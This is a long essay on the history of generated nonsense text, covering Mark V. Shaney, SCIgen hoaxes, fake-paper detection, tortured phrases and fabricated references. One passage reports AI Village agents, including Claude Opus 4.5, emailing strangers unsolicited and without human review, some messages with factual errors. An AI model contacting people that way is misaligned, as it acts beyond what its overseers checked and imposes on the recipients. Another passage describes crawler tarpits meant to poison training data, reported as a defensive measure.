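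The best-known evidence that the posts fooled anyone is a single paragraph Dewdney published five years later. He wrote that serious users sensed satire and wanted someone to "pull the plug", while others asked whether Shaney was a secret artificial intelligence project. His statement that "a few may even have thought" Shaney was a real and very disturbed person is a guess, and he concluded that the program probably fell short of passing for a sane writer.

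Later versions of the story make stronger claims. Stefan Strack, who wrote an MS-DOS version of the program in 1991, summarised the column as the story of "a riot on net.singles" in documentation that Dynamic Subspace quotes in *Mark V. Shaney v1.0, a Probabilistic Text Generator for MS-DOS*. According to the passage that Language Log reproduces, "many readers" thought a real person had written the posts. Neither account includes a count of how many readers believed in Shaney, saw through the joke, or skipped the posts.

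In one story, an angry reader drove to Bell Labs to confront Shaney, in one version from Ohio or somewhere else in the Midwest. In May 2025 a member of a Unix history mailing list asked whether it was true. Pike (2025), in *Mark V Shaney*, replied that it sounded like a corruption of something that happened at a conference of USENIX, the Unix users' association. Some net.singles regulars were organising a dinner, he wrote, and someone asked whether Mark was attending and would like to join them.

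The corrected story is much tamer but arguably better evidence. It comes from Pike, who was there, and involves someone who invited Shaney to dinner, apparently believing Shaney was a real person. But Pike was recalling a conversation from some forty years earlier and wasn't sure who else had been present. The invitation may also have been a joke.

The setting probably made the program's output much more convincing. A newsgroup post can be short, change the subject halfway through and ignore what anyone else has said. Shaney's posts were made of the group's own phrases, so they matched its topics and confessional tone. Readers in 1984 had little reason to suspect a machine, though some did. They had more reason to suspect a prank, which Shaney was, although a program chose the words. Pike had already run a joke newsgroup called net.suicide, where most of the regulars were invented characters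 whose messages people wrote by hand.

The program could also answer questions only by accident, but unanswered questions are unremarkable on a newsgroup, so this didn't give it away. If readers tolerated most strange posts, whoever wrote them, their tolerance of Shaney's is weak evidence about the program. A fair test would have asked readers to sort Shaney's posts from human ones, and counted both the Shaney posts they took for human and the human posts they took for Shaney's.

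Dewdney thought another program in the same column, Bonnie Firner's MELL, came a little closer to sounding sane. MELL was about 1,500 lines of BASIC code and wrote fantasy stories. It gave its characters traits such as size, occupation and magical power, chose their actions based on those traits, and fitted the results into ready-made sentence patterns. The output is peculiar ("He loves himself in the drought"), but it stays with the same warriors and the same drought because Firner designed it to, whereas a table of word triples cannot keep a text on one subject in that way.

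Pike also oversaw a 20-page Shaney commentary on the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, whose prose is notoriously difficult. Dewdney told readers where to write for a copy but doesn't report that anyone took it for scholarship.

### Unwanted text, forty years on

On Christmas Day 2025 Pike received an email thanking him for his work on the Go programming language, the UTF-8 character encoding and much else. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) traced the email to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage. AI Village gives language models a computer, an email account and an open-ended goal, which that day was to do random acts of kindness. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.5, found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's source code and wrote to him.

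Pike posted an obscene reply on Bluesky, attacking the money and toxic equipment that go into such systems, and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Willison sympathised. His own objection was that AI Village let its models email strangers without human review. In two weeks that autumn, they had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, though most went to addresses the models had made up. After the complaints, AI Village told the models to stop sending unsolicited email.

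Liberman also sympathised with Pike, but pointed out on Language Log that Pike had helped to develop one of the first systems to spread "AI slop" in the real world. The comparison is fair on consent, since neither Pike nor the readers of net.singles had asked for machine-written messages. It is weaker on deception, because the email named the model as its sender and carried a notice that an AI system had written it, while Shaney posted under a human-sounding name with no such notice. Pike was furious even though he had not been fooled, so angry replies on net.singles don't show that their writers thought Shaney was a person.

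People have also found a use for Markov text that requires no human readers. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, and some website owners want to make this crawling expensive. 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* describes Nepenthes, a free program named after a carnivorous plant. According to OSnews' *Nepenthes*, it generates an endless series of pages, each with dozens of links to more such pages. The pages are randomly generated but stay the same on every visit, so they look like ordinary files. The program responds slowly to waste the crawler's time and spare the server, and the owner can choose to fill the pages with Markov babble.

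*AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that the tarpit's developer, who goes by Aaron, says it traps every major crawler except OpenAI's. Its babble is also meant to poison any model trained on it. A server's logs can show that a crawler is stuck, but not whether a model got worse. Herman, a blogger who heard from owners of small sites struggling with crawlers, learned about Markov chains to build a similar babbler.

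Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, has a similar trap but fills it with AI-written pages, which it says are convincing enough to keep a crawler following the links. It also uses the trap to identify crawlers, reasoning that no human would go four links deep into AI-generated nonsense. Markov babble is less convincing but takes very little computation to produce, since each word requires only a random number and one table lookup.

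## SCIgen and the paper accepted without review

### Postmodernism from rules

In 1996 Andrew Bulhak of Monash University in Australia put the Postmodernism Generator online, a program that generates essays in postmodern cultural theory. Each visit to the page produced a new essay with a title, an invented scholar at a real university, section headings and citations. The program runs on the Dada Engine, Bulhak's general tool for generating random text from rules. *The Dada Engine*, a copy of the tool on GitHub with Bulhak's notes, lists other sets of rules for legalese, manifestos, crackpot rants and intimidating exam questions. McGowen emailed a sample essay around and joked that such papers were ready for the editors of *Social Text*, the journal that in 1996 published a hoax the physicist Alan Sokal had written himself.

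Bulhak's rules are recursive transition networks. A transition network represents possible sentences as paths along arrows between points. Most arrows carry a word. The program starts at one end, chooses an arrow at each point and outputs the words it passes. In a recursive network, an arrow can carry the name of another network instead. The program then works through that network and returns to where it left off. The second network may lead to a third, or back into the first, so the program keeps a list of places to return to. Bulhak's abstract, which the blog Memex (2002) quotes, relates these networks to context-free grammars. The two can generate exactly the same sets of sentences.

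The list of return places keeps long sentences grammatical. A sample essay in lecture slides from Brown University (2004) contains the words "either accept the neodialectic paradigm of expression or conclude", followed by a claim about law and the collapse of culture. A Markov chain of order 2 that has just output "of expression" uses only those two words to choose the next one. It would need seven words of context to include "either", and would then mostly be copying. Bulhak's program can follow a route that has "either" near its start and "or" further along. However many words it outputs in between, it returns to that route and outputs "or". The same method handles pairs nested inside other pairs. Ten open pairs require a list of ten places, whereas Chomsky's finite device needed 1,024 states.

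The rules don't cover what the sentences mean. Two sentences later, the same essay says we must choose between "dialectic situationism" and "the neoconceptual paradigm of narrative", as if the first choice had never come up.

### How SCIgen builds a paper

SCIgen generates phony computer science papers, much as Bulhak's program generates phony cultural theory papers. Three MIT graduate students, Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, wrote SCIgen in 2005. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* traces it to a high-school essay generator at SparkNotes, the study-guide website Krohn had co-founded, which also used a context-free grammar. Writing SCIgen took a week or two according to MIT News, and about three weeks according to Foster (2005), in *MIT Students' Program for Generating Phony Computer-Science Papers Produces a Winner*.

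The students wrote SCIgen's grammar by hand. It consists of "skeleton sentences", as Perkel calls them in *Need a paper?*, with slots for buzzwords. To fill the slots, the students collected about 3,500 terms and phrases from the computer-science literature.

The skeletons are easy to spot in the program's most famous paper, *Rooter*, by Stribling, Aguayo and Krohn. The abstract begins "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control", and goes on to say that the evaluation of web browsers might not have happened. The introduction opens in the same way, but with scholars, active networks and the simulation of Lamport clocks. (A Lamport clock is a way of putting events on different computers in order.) A few simplified rules are enough to produce both sentences:

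| Symbol | What the program can replace it with |
|---|---|
| SENTENCE | Many PEOPLE would agree that, had it not been for THING, the WORK might never have occurred. |
| WORK | ACTIVITY of THING |
| PEOPLE | physicists; scholars |
| ACTIVITY | evaluation; simulation |
| THING | congestion control; web browsers; active networks; Lamport clocks |

The program starts with SENTENCE and replaces it with the skeleton, which contains three more symbols. For PEOPLE it draws "scholars", and for THING it draws "web browsers". WORK has only one possible replacement, ACTIVITY of THING. The program draws "simulation" for the activity and "congestion control" for the thing. No symbols are left, so the sentence is finished:

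> Many scholars would agree that, had it not been for web browsers, the simulation of congestion control might never have occurred.

These rules allow 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 64 sentences. In a quarter of them, the same thing fills both slots, as in the claim that without web browsers nobody would have evaluated web browsers. Only these sentences are obviously true, and only by chance. With 20 kinds of people, 50 activities and 500 things, the same sentence pattern would produce 250 million sentences. If a further rule allowed THING to become "the WORK of THING", the number would be unlimited, because the program could write phrases like "the evaluation of the simulation of the evaluation of web browsers" at any length.

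The grammar also lays out the whole paper. *Rooter* has an abstract, an introduction, sections on architecture, implementation and results, a survey of related work, and a conclusion. It also has diagrams and graphs, though one graph gives latency in degrees Celsius and another gives the time since 1977 in teraflops, a unit of computing speed. The 22 references are invented too. One lists Stephen Hawking as a co-author of a paper on wireless networking, along with Schrödinger, who appears twice. The program picks one name for the invented system, "Rooter", and reuses it throughout.

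The students who wrote SCIgen recognised the patterns themselves and typed them in. The program has no table of word counts and was not trained on anything, so it is not a Markov generator like Mark V. Shaney, although people often take it for one. "Markov models" do occur in *Rooter*, as one of the buzzwords. *How a fake-paper generator tricked scientific journals, 20 years later*, a retrospective from the students' own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, mistakenly credits the program with the pattern-recognition skills of machine learning.

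The difference affects how much the program's fluency counts as evidence. Mark V. Shaney's better phrases came from people who posted on net.singles, while SCIgen's came from three distributed computing researchers who knew how papers in their field sound, including the excuses. *Rooter* twice admits that someone else published an idea first, but claims that its authors had already had it and "could not publish it until now due to red tape". Even the mistakes seem to be handwritten. "Much-touted" appears twice as "much-tauted", and three of the references are to the "NTT Techincal Review", presumably because someone mistyped each phrase once in the rules and the program has reproduced it ever since.

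The students did not intend any of this to be hard to detect. On MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen* website, they give their aim as "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". *Rooter* includes the finding that "four years of hard work were wasted on this project".

A single generated sentence can still pass as genuine. Stan Kelly-Bootle noted in ACM Queue in 2005 that a sentence *The Times* had quoted as obvious gibberish was sound. The sentence described a comparison of throughput on three operating systems, all of them real or about to be released, and engineers do make such comparisons. Kelly-Bootle thought that readers who found something odd might assume it was outside their specialty. Several experts would have to read the whole paper to filter out gibberish reliably.

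### Two submissions to Orlando

The students wrote SCIgen because they kept receiving spam emails asking for submissions to the World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics (WMSCI), which was to meet in Orlando, Florida, in July 2005. The conference charged each attendee $390, according to New Scientist's *Gibberish in print* (2005). Stribling told Foster that it was probably just a way of making money and had no strong peer review.

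They sent it two generated papers. At the end of March, the organiser, Nagib Callaos, wrote that the conference had accepted *Rooter* as a "non-reviewed paper". Foster reports that Callaos did not comment on the paper's content. His email did mention that every accepted paper, reviewed or not, was a candidate for best paper of its session, and so for a second round of review at a journal he also edited.

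The conference rejected the other paper, "The Influence of Probabilistic Methodologies on Networking". When the students asked for the reviews, Callaos cited a 1983 study in which 54% of rejection letters gave some justification, but he did not justify this rejection.

The hoax became public in April, and Callaos defended the decision in a long letter. He wrote that a computer program had picked at least three reviewers at random from each paper's field, to keep the organisers' preferences out of the choice. A small share of papers had received no reviews by the deadline. The organisers thought it unfair to refuse a paper that no reviewer had advised them to refuse, so they accepted these as non-reviewed. The conference's website had announced this policy in advance, and it had recently applied to 10–15% of papers. Some authors withdrew when they heard that nobody had reviewed their work.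 Callaos argued that those who stayed were fully responsible for what they had written, and that hoaxers had abused a rule he meant as a kindness.

This defence is partly fair, because many respectable conferences accept talks on the strength of a short abstract, and this one did label its unreviewed papers when it accepted them. But the policy counts a reviewer's silence in a paper's favour, so a paper can be accepted because its reviewers were too busy to respond. Callaos also went rather far in arguing that "peer review" is too vague a term to hold anyone to. He wrote that if a peer must be of equal academic rank, then his conference was "definitely not making" peer reviews.

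He also told Frost (2005), in *Scientific Conference Falls for Gibberish Prank*, that bogus papers should not be in the programme and that the organisers were re-examining their procedures. The organisers withdrew the invitation and, according to *Hoax paper fools cybernetic boffins*, a press report from the time, refunded the students' fee. From 2006 the conference accepted only reviewed papers.

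By then 165 people had donated $2,401.43 over 72 hours to send the students to Orlando. The students went anyway, rented a room in the conference hotel and held "The 6th Annual North American Symposium on Methodologies, Theory, and Information". They gave three randomly generated talks, using false names and wearing false moustaches, and put a film of the event online.

### Nobody on record as fooled

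*Rooter* was accepted without review, but in the popular version of the story, experts read it and believed it. Kelly-Bootle wrote of "the duping" of the conference's reviewers. The headline of MIT's own tenth-anniversary article has the students fooling "the world of scientific journals", though WMSCI was a conference and the article's text correctly reports a non-reviewed acceptance. In the laboratory's retrospective ten years after that, SCIgen "fooled a major conference".

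No account of the episode identifies a reviewer who read *Rooter* and approved it. Callaos called the paper non-reviewed in his acceptance email, which he sent before the students revealed the hoax. This suggests that he did not make up the lack of reviews to protect his reviewers' reputation.

The only reader on record is a reviewer who, Callaos wrote, had already told the organisers about a paper that seemed to be a joke. He doesn't say which paper. It could have been the one the organisers rejected, which would explain the rejection, or another hoaxer's.

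When a conference accepts a paper only because reviewers failed to reply, the likelihood ratio of that acceptance is about 1, because a sound paper is no likelier than nonsense to get in this way. The ratio could be slightly below 1 if reviewers reply more quickly to papers that interest them. *Rooter*'s acceptance shows that WMSCI would accept a paper without review, but not how convincing SCIgen's prose was, since any four pages of text might have got in the same way.

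The students' website recommends SCIgen for generating submissions to conferences "that you suspect might have very low submission standards", which is a claim about conferences. MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reported in 2005 that Stribling thought the acceptance had proved their point. That point didn't depend on how good an imitation the paper was, and they would have had a problem only if the conference had rejected both papers. Ten years later, Stribling described their aim as getting back at the people who were spamming them, and perhaps making others more aware of the practice.

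### A session chair in Wuhan

The students released SCIgen's code and let anyone generate a paper on their website, so other people soon repeated the experiment. (Someone later adapted the program for mathematics, as Mathgen.) In December 2008 a hoaxer calling himself Herbert Schlangemann, after a Swedish short film, got "Towards the Simulation of E-commerce" into a software-engineering conference in Wuhan, China. The paper appeared in the online library of the IEEE, a large professional association for engineers. According to 11011110's *The notion that hackers worldwide interfere with context-free grammar* (2008), a blog post whose title is a phrase from the paper, the paper had a footnote thanking "the automatic CS Paper Generator" for its support. The IEEE soon took the paper down.

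In Slashdot's *Software-Generated Paper Accepted At IEEE Conference* (2008), the hoaxer announced that the conference had accepted the paper "with review" and had chosen Schlangemann to chair a session. The conference did provide a review comment, whereas WMSCI had provided none. The comment begins by describing the paper as presenting cooperative technology and classical communication, a phrase from the first line of the abstract. It then repeats a nonsensical result about two algorithms, praises the analysis as insightful, and advises the authors to "develop ideas more cogently" and connect them with clearer transitions.

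Somebody therefore opened the file, or ran a program on it, and copied some phrases. The advice would suit almost any paper, so the comment is poor evidence that anyone tried to understand this one. The acceptance may also have meant less than it seemed to. An anonymous Slashdot commenter who had served on conference committees pointed out that the paper was in the poster session, and that some conferences move all their rejected papers there so that authors can get their travel paid. Nobody established whether this conference did. In 2009 someone using the same pseudonym got another SCIgen paper into a different conference in Wuhan, this time as a talk.

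### Eight hundred dollars for a journal article

Phil Davis tested a journal, where skipping review is harder to excuse than at a conference. He described the test in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog on academic publishing. Bentham Science had been inviting him to publish in its journals, which charge authors a fee and are free to read. On 29 January 2009 he submitted a SCIgen paper called "Deconstructing Access Points" to one of them, *The Open Information Science Journal*. He gave it two invented authors from the Center for Research in Applied Phrenology and hoped someone would notice that the initials spell CRAP.

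Nearly four months later, Bentham told Davis it had accepted the paper "after peer-reviewing process" and asked him to send $800 to a post office box in the United Arab Emirates. Davis withdrew the paper, saying he had found several errors in it.

Davis received no reviewers' comments, and he thought that anyone who could read English would have seen that the paper made no sense, so he inferred that nobody had reviewed it. That is reasonable, but the missing comments don't prove it, because a careless reviewer might have ticked a box without writing anything. The Bentham case differs from WMSCI's mainly in honesty, because Bentham told Davis that his paper had been reviewed, whereas WMSCI admitted to its authors that theirs had not. The Scientist's *Editors quit after fake paper flap* reports that an immunologist on the advisory board of another Bentham journal resigned after reading about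 the hoax.

Davis was careful about what one case could show, partly because a different Bentham journal had reviewed and rejected a SCIgen paper, "A Study of Wide-Area Networks", earlier that year. He concluded that the publisher applied peer review inconsistently. WMSCI had also accepted one generated paper and rejected another. One acceptance in two attempts is very weak evidence of how often a venue accepts nonsense, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

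He also asked whether fees from authors give a publisher a reason to accept anything. Readers replied that he had sent nothing to subscription journals for comparison. One pointed out that *Applied Mathematics and Computation*, a long-established subscription journal published by Elsevier, had accepted a SCIgen paper in 2007 and later retracted it. Fees may well make the problem worse, but a journal can evidently accept a nonsense paper without them.

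### Three reviewers who did read it

A less famous hoax from 2009 is much closer to the popular story. SCIgen generated most of "Optimizing Throughput by Modified IPv6 Headers", and a networking conference called ICSNC accepted it with three sets of comments. The hoaxers reproduce the reviews on *A take on bogus conferences*, computer scientist Eugen Staab's page at Hochschule Kaiserslautern.

The first reviewer, who mentioned working on the internet protocol IPv6, had plainly read the text line by line. This reviewer asked why the authors were writing a paper about something that, in the paper's words, "may or may not actually hold in reality". The reviewer also requested references and complained about vague wording, but praised Section V. The second reviewer found the paper promising, though a little arrogant in places. The third approved of how much the authors had read.

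The reviewers do seem to have been fooled, since they took a mostly generated paper for the work of real researchers who wrote badly and offered advice on improving it. The hoaxers wrote some of it themselves, so SCIgen's text was only partly responsible. The reviewers objected to one sentence after another, as Kelly-Bootle might have predicted, but never concluded that the whole paper was nonsense. The third reviewer came closest, unable to tell what problem the paper addressed and noting that the authors had not explained how they obtained their graphs, which the reviewer thought was rather important. The conference accepted the paper anyway.

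## Generated nonsense in the published literature

### The twenty-first most cited scientist

In 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to make a fictitious researcher one of the most cited scientists in the world on Google Scholar, the free search engine for academic papers. He named the researcher Ike Antkare, a pun on "I can't care". Several online tools use Google Scholar's citation counts to rank researchers by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

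In *One of the great stars in the scientific firmament*, Labbé describes how he got generated papers into Google Scholar's index. He modified SCIgen to make a list of 100 titles and then write a paper for each, with all 100 titles in its bibliography. Google Scholar indexed a paper only if it cited something already in the index, so papers that cited only each other would not qualify. Labbé therefore generated one more document, a doctoral thesis from the "United Saints of Earth" that cited only real papers, and added it to every bibliography. Those citations qualified the thesis for the index, which allowed the other 100 papers to qualify by citing it.

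In theory, each paper would have 100 citations, including one from itself, giving Antkare an h-index of 100. It reached 94, which put him 21st in one tool's ranking, where Sigmund Freud was first with 183 and Albert Einstein 36th with 84. Nobody had to read Antkare's work for this to happen, so his ranking is evidence only about a program that counts references. Labbé warned that the same trick could promote or discredit a real person. Researchers in Granada later raised their own scores by uploading six fake papers with long lists of references to their earlier work, according to Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014).

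### The distance between two texts

Libraries pay for databases such as IEEE's partly because publishers are supposed to have selected the contents. Cyril Labbé and Dominique Labbé tested that assumption in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2013), using a measure called intertextual distance. It compares how often two texts use each word:

D(A, B) = ½ Σ |*f*_A(*w*) − *f*_B(*w*)|

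Here *f*_A(*w*) is the share of text A's words that are the word *w*, and the sum runs over every word in either text. Take "The cache improves the network" as text A and "The network improves a protocol" as text B:

| Word | Share of A | Share of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| cache | 1/5 | 0 | 1/5 |
| improves | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| network | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
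| protocol | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The differences add up to 4/5, so the distance is 0.4. Texts with no words in common have a distance of 1, and texts that use the same words at the same rates have a distance of 0. Word order makes no difference, so "The network improves the cache" is at distance 0 from text A, although it makes the opposite claim. The measure therefore cannot detect nonsense as such. It detects SCIgen's papers because they all draw on the same hand-written sentences, and so use much the same words at much the same rates.

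Antkare's collected works then served as a reference set. In the slides *Génération et détection automatique de faux articles scientifiques*, Labbé (2014) reports that 236 other SCIgen papers were all at a distance of between 0.32 and 0.37 from the nearest Antkare paper. Papers from a version of SCIgen adapted to physics were between 0.42 and 0.48 away. He also tested 15,338 papers from arXiv, a repository where researchers post their work without peer review. Calling a paper fake whenever its nearest neighbour was fake produced nine errors, eight of them papers in languages other than English, which were far from all the other papers. Adding a cut-off at 0.55 avoids all nine errors. Labbé put the risk of a false alarm below that cut-off at less than one in 100,000. The test is very good, but the arXiv results can't establish a figure that small, since 15,338 papers without an error only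 show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 5,000.

SCIgen papers also have a smaller vocabulary than real computer-science papers. In samples of 10,000 words, Labbé and colleagues found about 1,540 different words in SCIgen papers and 2,180 in real ones. SCIgen's sentences are shorter and more uniform. Half the text of the real papers is in sentences of more than 23 words, while half of SCIgen's text is in sentences of more than about 17.

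Markov text does not have a small vocabulary, because it takes its words from real writing, but a program can distinguish it from real papers too. Fahrenberg, Biondi and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Global Similarity between Texts*, fed 42 computer-science papers to a Markov generator of order 3 and mixed 50 of its outputs with 50 SCIgen papers and 97 papers from arXiv. Their measure of the distance between texts also takes account of longer runs of words. One method of grouping the texts by distance separated the three kinds, except for two arXiv papers that PDF conversion had reduced to strings of vowels. Another method gave unclear results.

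### More than 120 papers withdrawn

Labbé and Labbé found 85 SCIgen papers in IEEE's database. A search for SCIgen's stock opening sentences had led to a 2009 IEEE conference that reported accepting only 28% of its regular submissions. IEEE removed the 85 papers without publicity. Cyril Labbé kept looking, and in February 2014 Nature reported that IEEE and Springer were removing more than 120 papers in all, over 100 from IEEE and 16 from Springer. The papers came from more than 30 conference proceedings published between 2008 and 2013, and most of the conferences had taken place in China. On its pages for the latest batch, IEEE gave no reason for the papers' absence.

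One of the papers, from a 2013 conference on quality and reliability in Chengdu, described an effort to disprove that spreadsheets can be made "knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". According to the conference's website, all manuscripts were "reviewed for merits and contents".

Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed, while IEEE would not say whether its own were supposed to have been. When Labbé wrote to the editors and authors, few replied. One editor denied having been programme chair of a conference that listed him in that role. One author said he had submitted his paper to test the conference, but gave no details. An author named on the spreadsheet paper told Nature that he had first heard of it when the organisers contacted his university, and that he did not know why his name was on it. It was unclear who had submitted most of these papers, or why. Richard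 Van Noorden, who wrote the story, doubted that they were hoaxes, because hoaxers would have revealed the trick.

Springer, which later put its own total at 18, funded a doctoral student in Labbé's group to develop better detection. The result was SciDetect, a program for finding generated papers. *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015), which announced the program's release, states that Springer was already using it to help evaluate papers before production.

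### Searching for the grammar's own sentences

Labbé could not be sure he had found every generated paper, because measuring a distance requires the full text and he could not automatically download whole subscription databases. Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, avoided this problem by searching for phrases. SCIgen fills the slots in its sentences at random, but the words around the slots are fixed. A full-text search engine can therefore be used to find papers that contain both "would agree that, had it not been for" and "might never have occurred", whatever words come between them.

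They call such phrases fingerprints and extracted them from the grammar by hand. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, runs the search on a public website, the Problematic Paper Screener. In June 2026 its list, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, included 257 fingerprints for SCIgen. The phrase "this may or may not actually hold in reality" matched the most papers, 109. "Motorola bag telephone" matched 40. The sentence about four years of hard work wasted on the project, which also appears in *Rooter*, matched 68.

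The detector had a precision of 83.6%, so SCIgen had generated about five in six of the papers it flagged. The false alarms presumably include articles about SCIgen that quote it. Precision does not measure how many generated papers the search missed, and anyone could have evaded the search by rewriting the fixed phrases. A match is still very strong evidence. The two researchers estimated that SCIgen generated about 4.29 of every million papers in the whole literature, so a match raises the odds that a paper came from SCIgen from roughly four in a million to five to one, a likelihood ratio of about a million.

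"Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature" (2021) identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers, and estimated that they made up 75 of every million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed 34. The other 197 were still available, in some cases for sale, with no warning to readers. Silent removal is a poor remedy because it doesn't alert people who have already cited or downloaded the paper.

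The bibliographies revealed a motive that was unknown in 2014. SCIgen makes up its references, but in some of these papers somebody had replaced them with references to genuine work and left the rest of the nonsense alone. That makes little sense as a joke, but it is an efficient way to manufacture citations, because a citation index counts a published paper's references whatever the rest of the paper contains. The same trick had been used for Antkare on Google Scholar, but here it was used in the paid databases and benefited real researchers. It does not explain every case, because a person can also use a generated paper simply to lengthen a list of publications, and neither purpose requires the text to make sense.

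*Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) reports that publishers including ACM, IEEE and Springer retracted SCIgen papers within a few months of the study. The total number of SCIgen papers found has grown slowly since. *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2025) puts it at more than 280, some of them still in circulation.

### Bosom peril

Cabanac and Labbé, with the mathematician Alexander Magazinov, came across a stranger kind of prose in recent papers, which called artificial intelligence "counterfeit consciousness" and big data "colossal information". They named the phenomenon in *Tortured phrases* (2021). A tortured phrase is an odd expression used in place of an established technical term, typically made by swapping each word for a synonym. Breast cancer becomes "bosom peril", a random forest, which is a common machine learning method, becomes an "irregular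 timberland", and the naïve Bayes classifier becomes "gullible Bayes".

Such phrases come from paraphrasing software. Plagiarism checkers look for matching strings of words, so someone who copies a published text can run it through a program that replaces words with synonyms. The program doesn't treat "random access" as a fixed term, or "access" as a noun, so it outputs "arbitrary get right of passage to". The three researchers found free websites that do this.

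SCIgen generates fluent text with no substance. The paraphrasing software behind tortured papers may instead start from a sound paper and ruin its prose, so any substance that survives is someone else's work.

The phrases were most concentrated in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, an established Elsevier journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance was 161 days for articles published from 2018 to 2020, but only 25 days for those published in early 2021. Thirty papers had the same submission, revision and acceptance dates, to within a day, even though they belonged to three special issues and the regular programme. Cabanac counted at least 400 problematic articles each in this journal and Springer's *Arabian Journal of Geosciences*. Elsevier asked experts to reassess its suspect papers.

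Tortured phrases appear in far more papers than SCIgen text does. CNRS News reports that 416 papers published in 2018 contained at least two tortured phrases, followed by 638 in 2019, 1,135 in 2020 and more than 1,500 in 2021. The 2021 figure is about 250 per million papers, roughly sixty times the rate for SCIgen. By January 2025 the screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases and had contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. The list of phrases has grown from 30 in May 2021 to 6,545 in June 2026.

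Single matches are unreliable because "neural organization", for example, is a legitimate term in brain research. The Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* therefore lists a paper only if it contains five of the phrases or at least one unmistakable phrase, such as "sign to clamor" for "signal to noise". The listed papers make up 3% of all papers with any match.

In 2021 the three researchers suspected that neural language models had written some of this text. They ran abstracts through a detector built for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it flagged an unusually high share of those from *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They said they had no definitive proof and named translation and rewriting software as other possible sources. Within months Cabanac was describing tortured phrases as plagiarism by thesaurus, and that explanation of the phrases has held up. It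 may not explain every flagged abstract, and in the same document he still wanted a study of how those had been produced.

Text from large language models reached journals soon afterwards and left different traces. By January 2025 the screener had found more than 70 papers containing leftovers from ChatGPT, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot" or the label of the button for regenerating a response. Cabanac and Labbé described these as a tiny fraction of the papers containing generated text, since anyone who reads the text before submitting it will delete such phrases.

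Invented references are harder to spot. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. The share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The sharpest rise began in mid-2024, and the researchers noted that it coincided with the spread of AI writing tools. A paper with one invented reference may report a real study whose authors did not check their bibliography, unlike the citation fraudsters' papers, which put real references under fake text.

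### Unable to tell, or never looked

Some people conclude from the SCIgen papers in the databases that experts in computing cannot tell nonsense from science, and others that no expert read the papers before publication.

The rarity of SCIgen papers, about 75 per million or one in 13,000, is evidence against the first conclusion, but weaker evidence than it seems. SCIgen is free and takes moments to run, so if its output regularly got past experts, we would expect people desperate for publications to have used it far more. But the rate depends on how many people tried as well as how many succeeded, and nobody knows how many submissions were rejected. The rate would be the same whether there were a hundred generated submissions for every million published papers, with most accepted, or ten thousand, with nearly all rejected. SCIgen papers are also such a tiny part of the computing literature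 that they are little evidence of how reviewers in the field usually work.

The success of intertextual distance does not prove that a reviewer would have caught the same papers, because a program that measures vocabulary uses information human readers don't have. Nobody notices that a four-page paper has a quarter fewer different words than it should. SCIgen's fingerprints are visible on the page, so they are better evidence that a reviewer could have caught the papers. A reviewer does not need to know SCIgen, or much about networks, to question a statement that the data prove four years of work were wasted. Tortured phrases are even easier to spot, since anyone qualified to review a machine-learning paper knows the term "random forest" and can recognize a garbled substitute.

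Some reviewers read such sentences and keep reviewing. One of those who approved the mostly generated paper on IPv6 headers in 2009 objected to the words "may or may not actually hold in reality", but treated them as a lapse in an otherwise reviewable paper. Of the fingerprint phrases on the screener's list, that one now finds the most papers. Springer said its proceedings were peer reviewed, which may mean that this happened elsewhere too, or only that the organisers had promised a review. Without the reviews, it is impossible to tell which. At least one conference listed a programme chair who said he had never held the post.

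The second conclusion fits most of these papers better. It explains why the text could be so careless, why people who wanted citations edited only the references, and why thirty papers could pass through a journal on the same dates. It also explains why 197 papers stayed available for years, since a widely read paper would probably have drawn a complaint. A few papers did draw complaints. Jeremy Stribling, one of SCIgen's creators, told Nature that "good citizens" occasionally emailed to report one. An editor who was in on the fraud would produce much the same pattern, and the text would not have needed to fool anyone in that case either.

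arXiv makes a useful comparison. It has no peer review, but it screens submissions with software that analyses their text, and Cabanac reports that it had wrongly accepted just one SCIgen paper. IEEE's proceedings contained more than a hundred. Fraudsters have less reason to try arXiv, because a paper there earns less credit than one in a conference's proceedings, so the gap overstates the difference in vigilance. But arXiv's software has no understanding of computer science, and it was enough to keep nearly all of SCIgen's output out.

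## Experiments that showed generated nonsense to readers

The reviews of most SCIgen papers in the databases have never become public, so these papers provide little evidence of what happens when someone reads generated nonsense. A few hoaxes and experiments provide more because their records include a referee's comments or a count of readers' answers.

### A theorem without a proof

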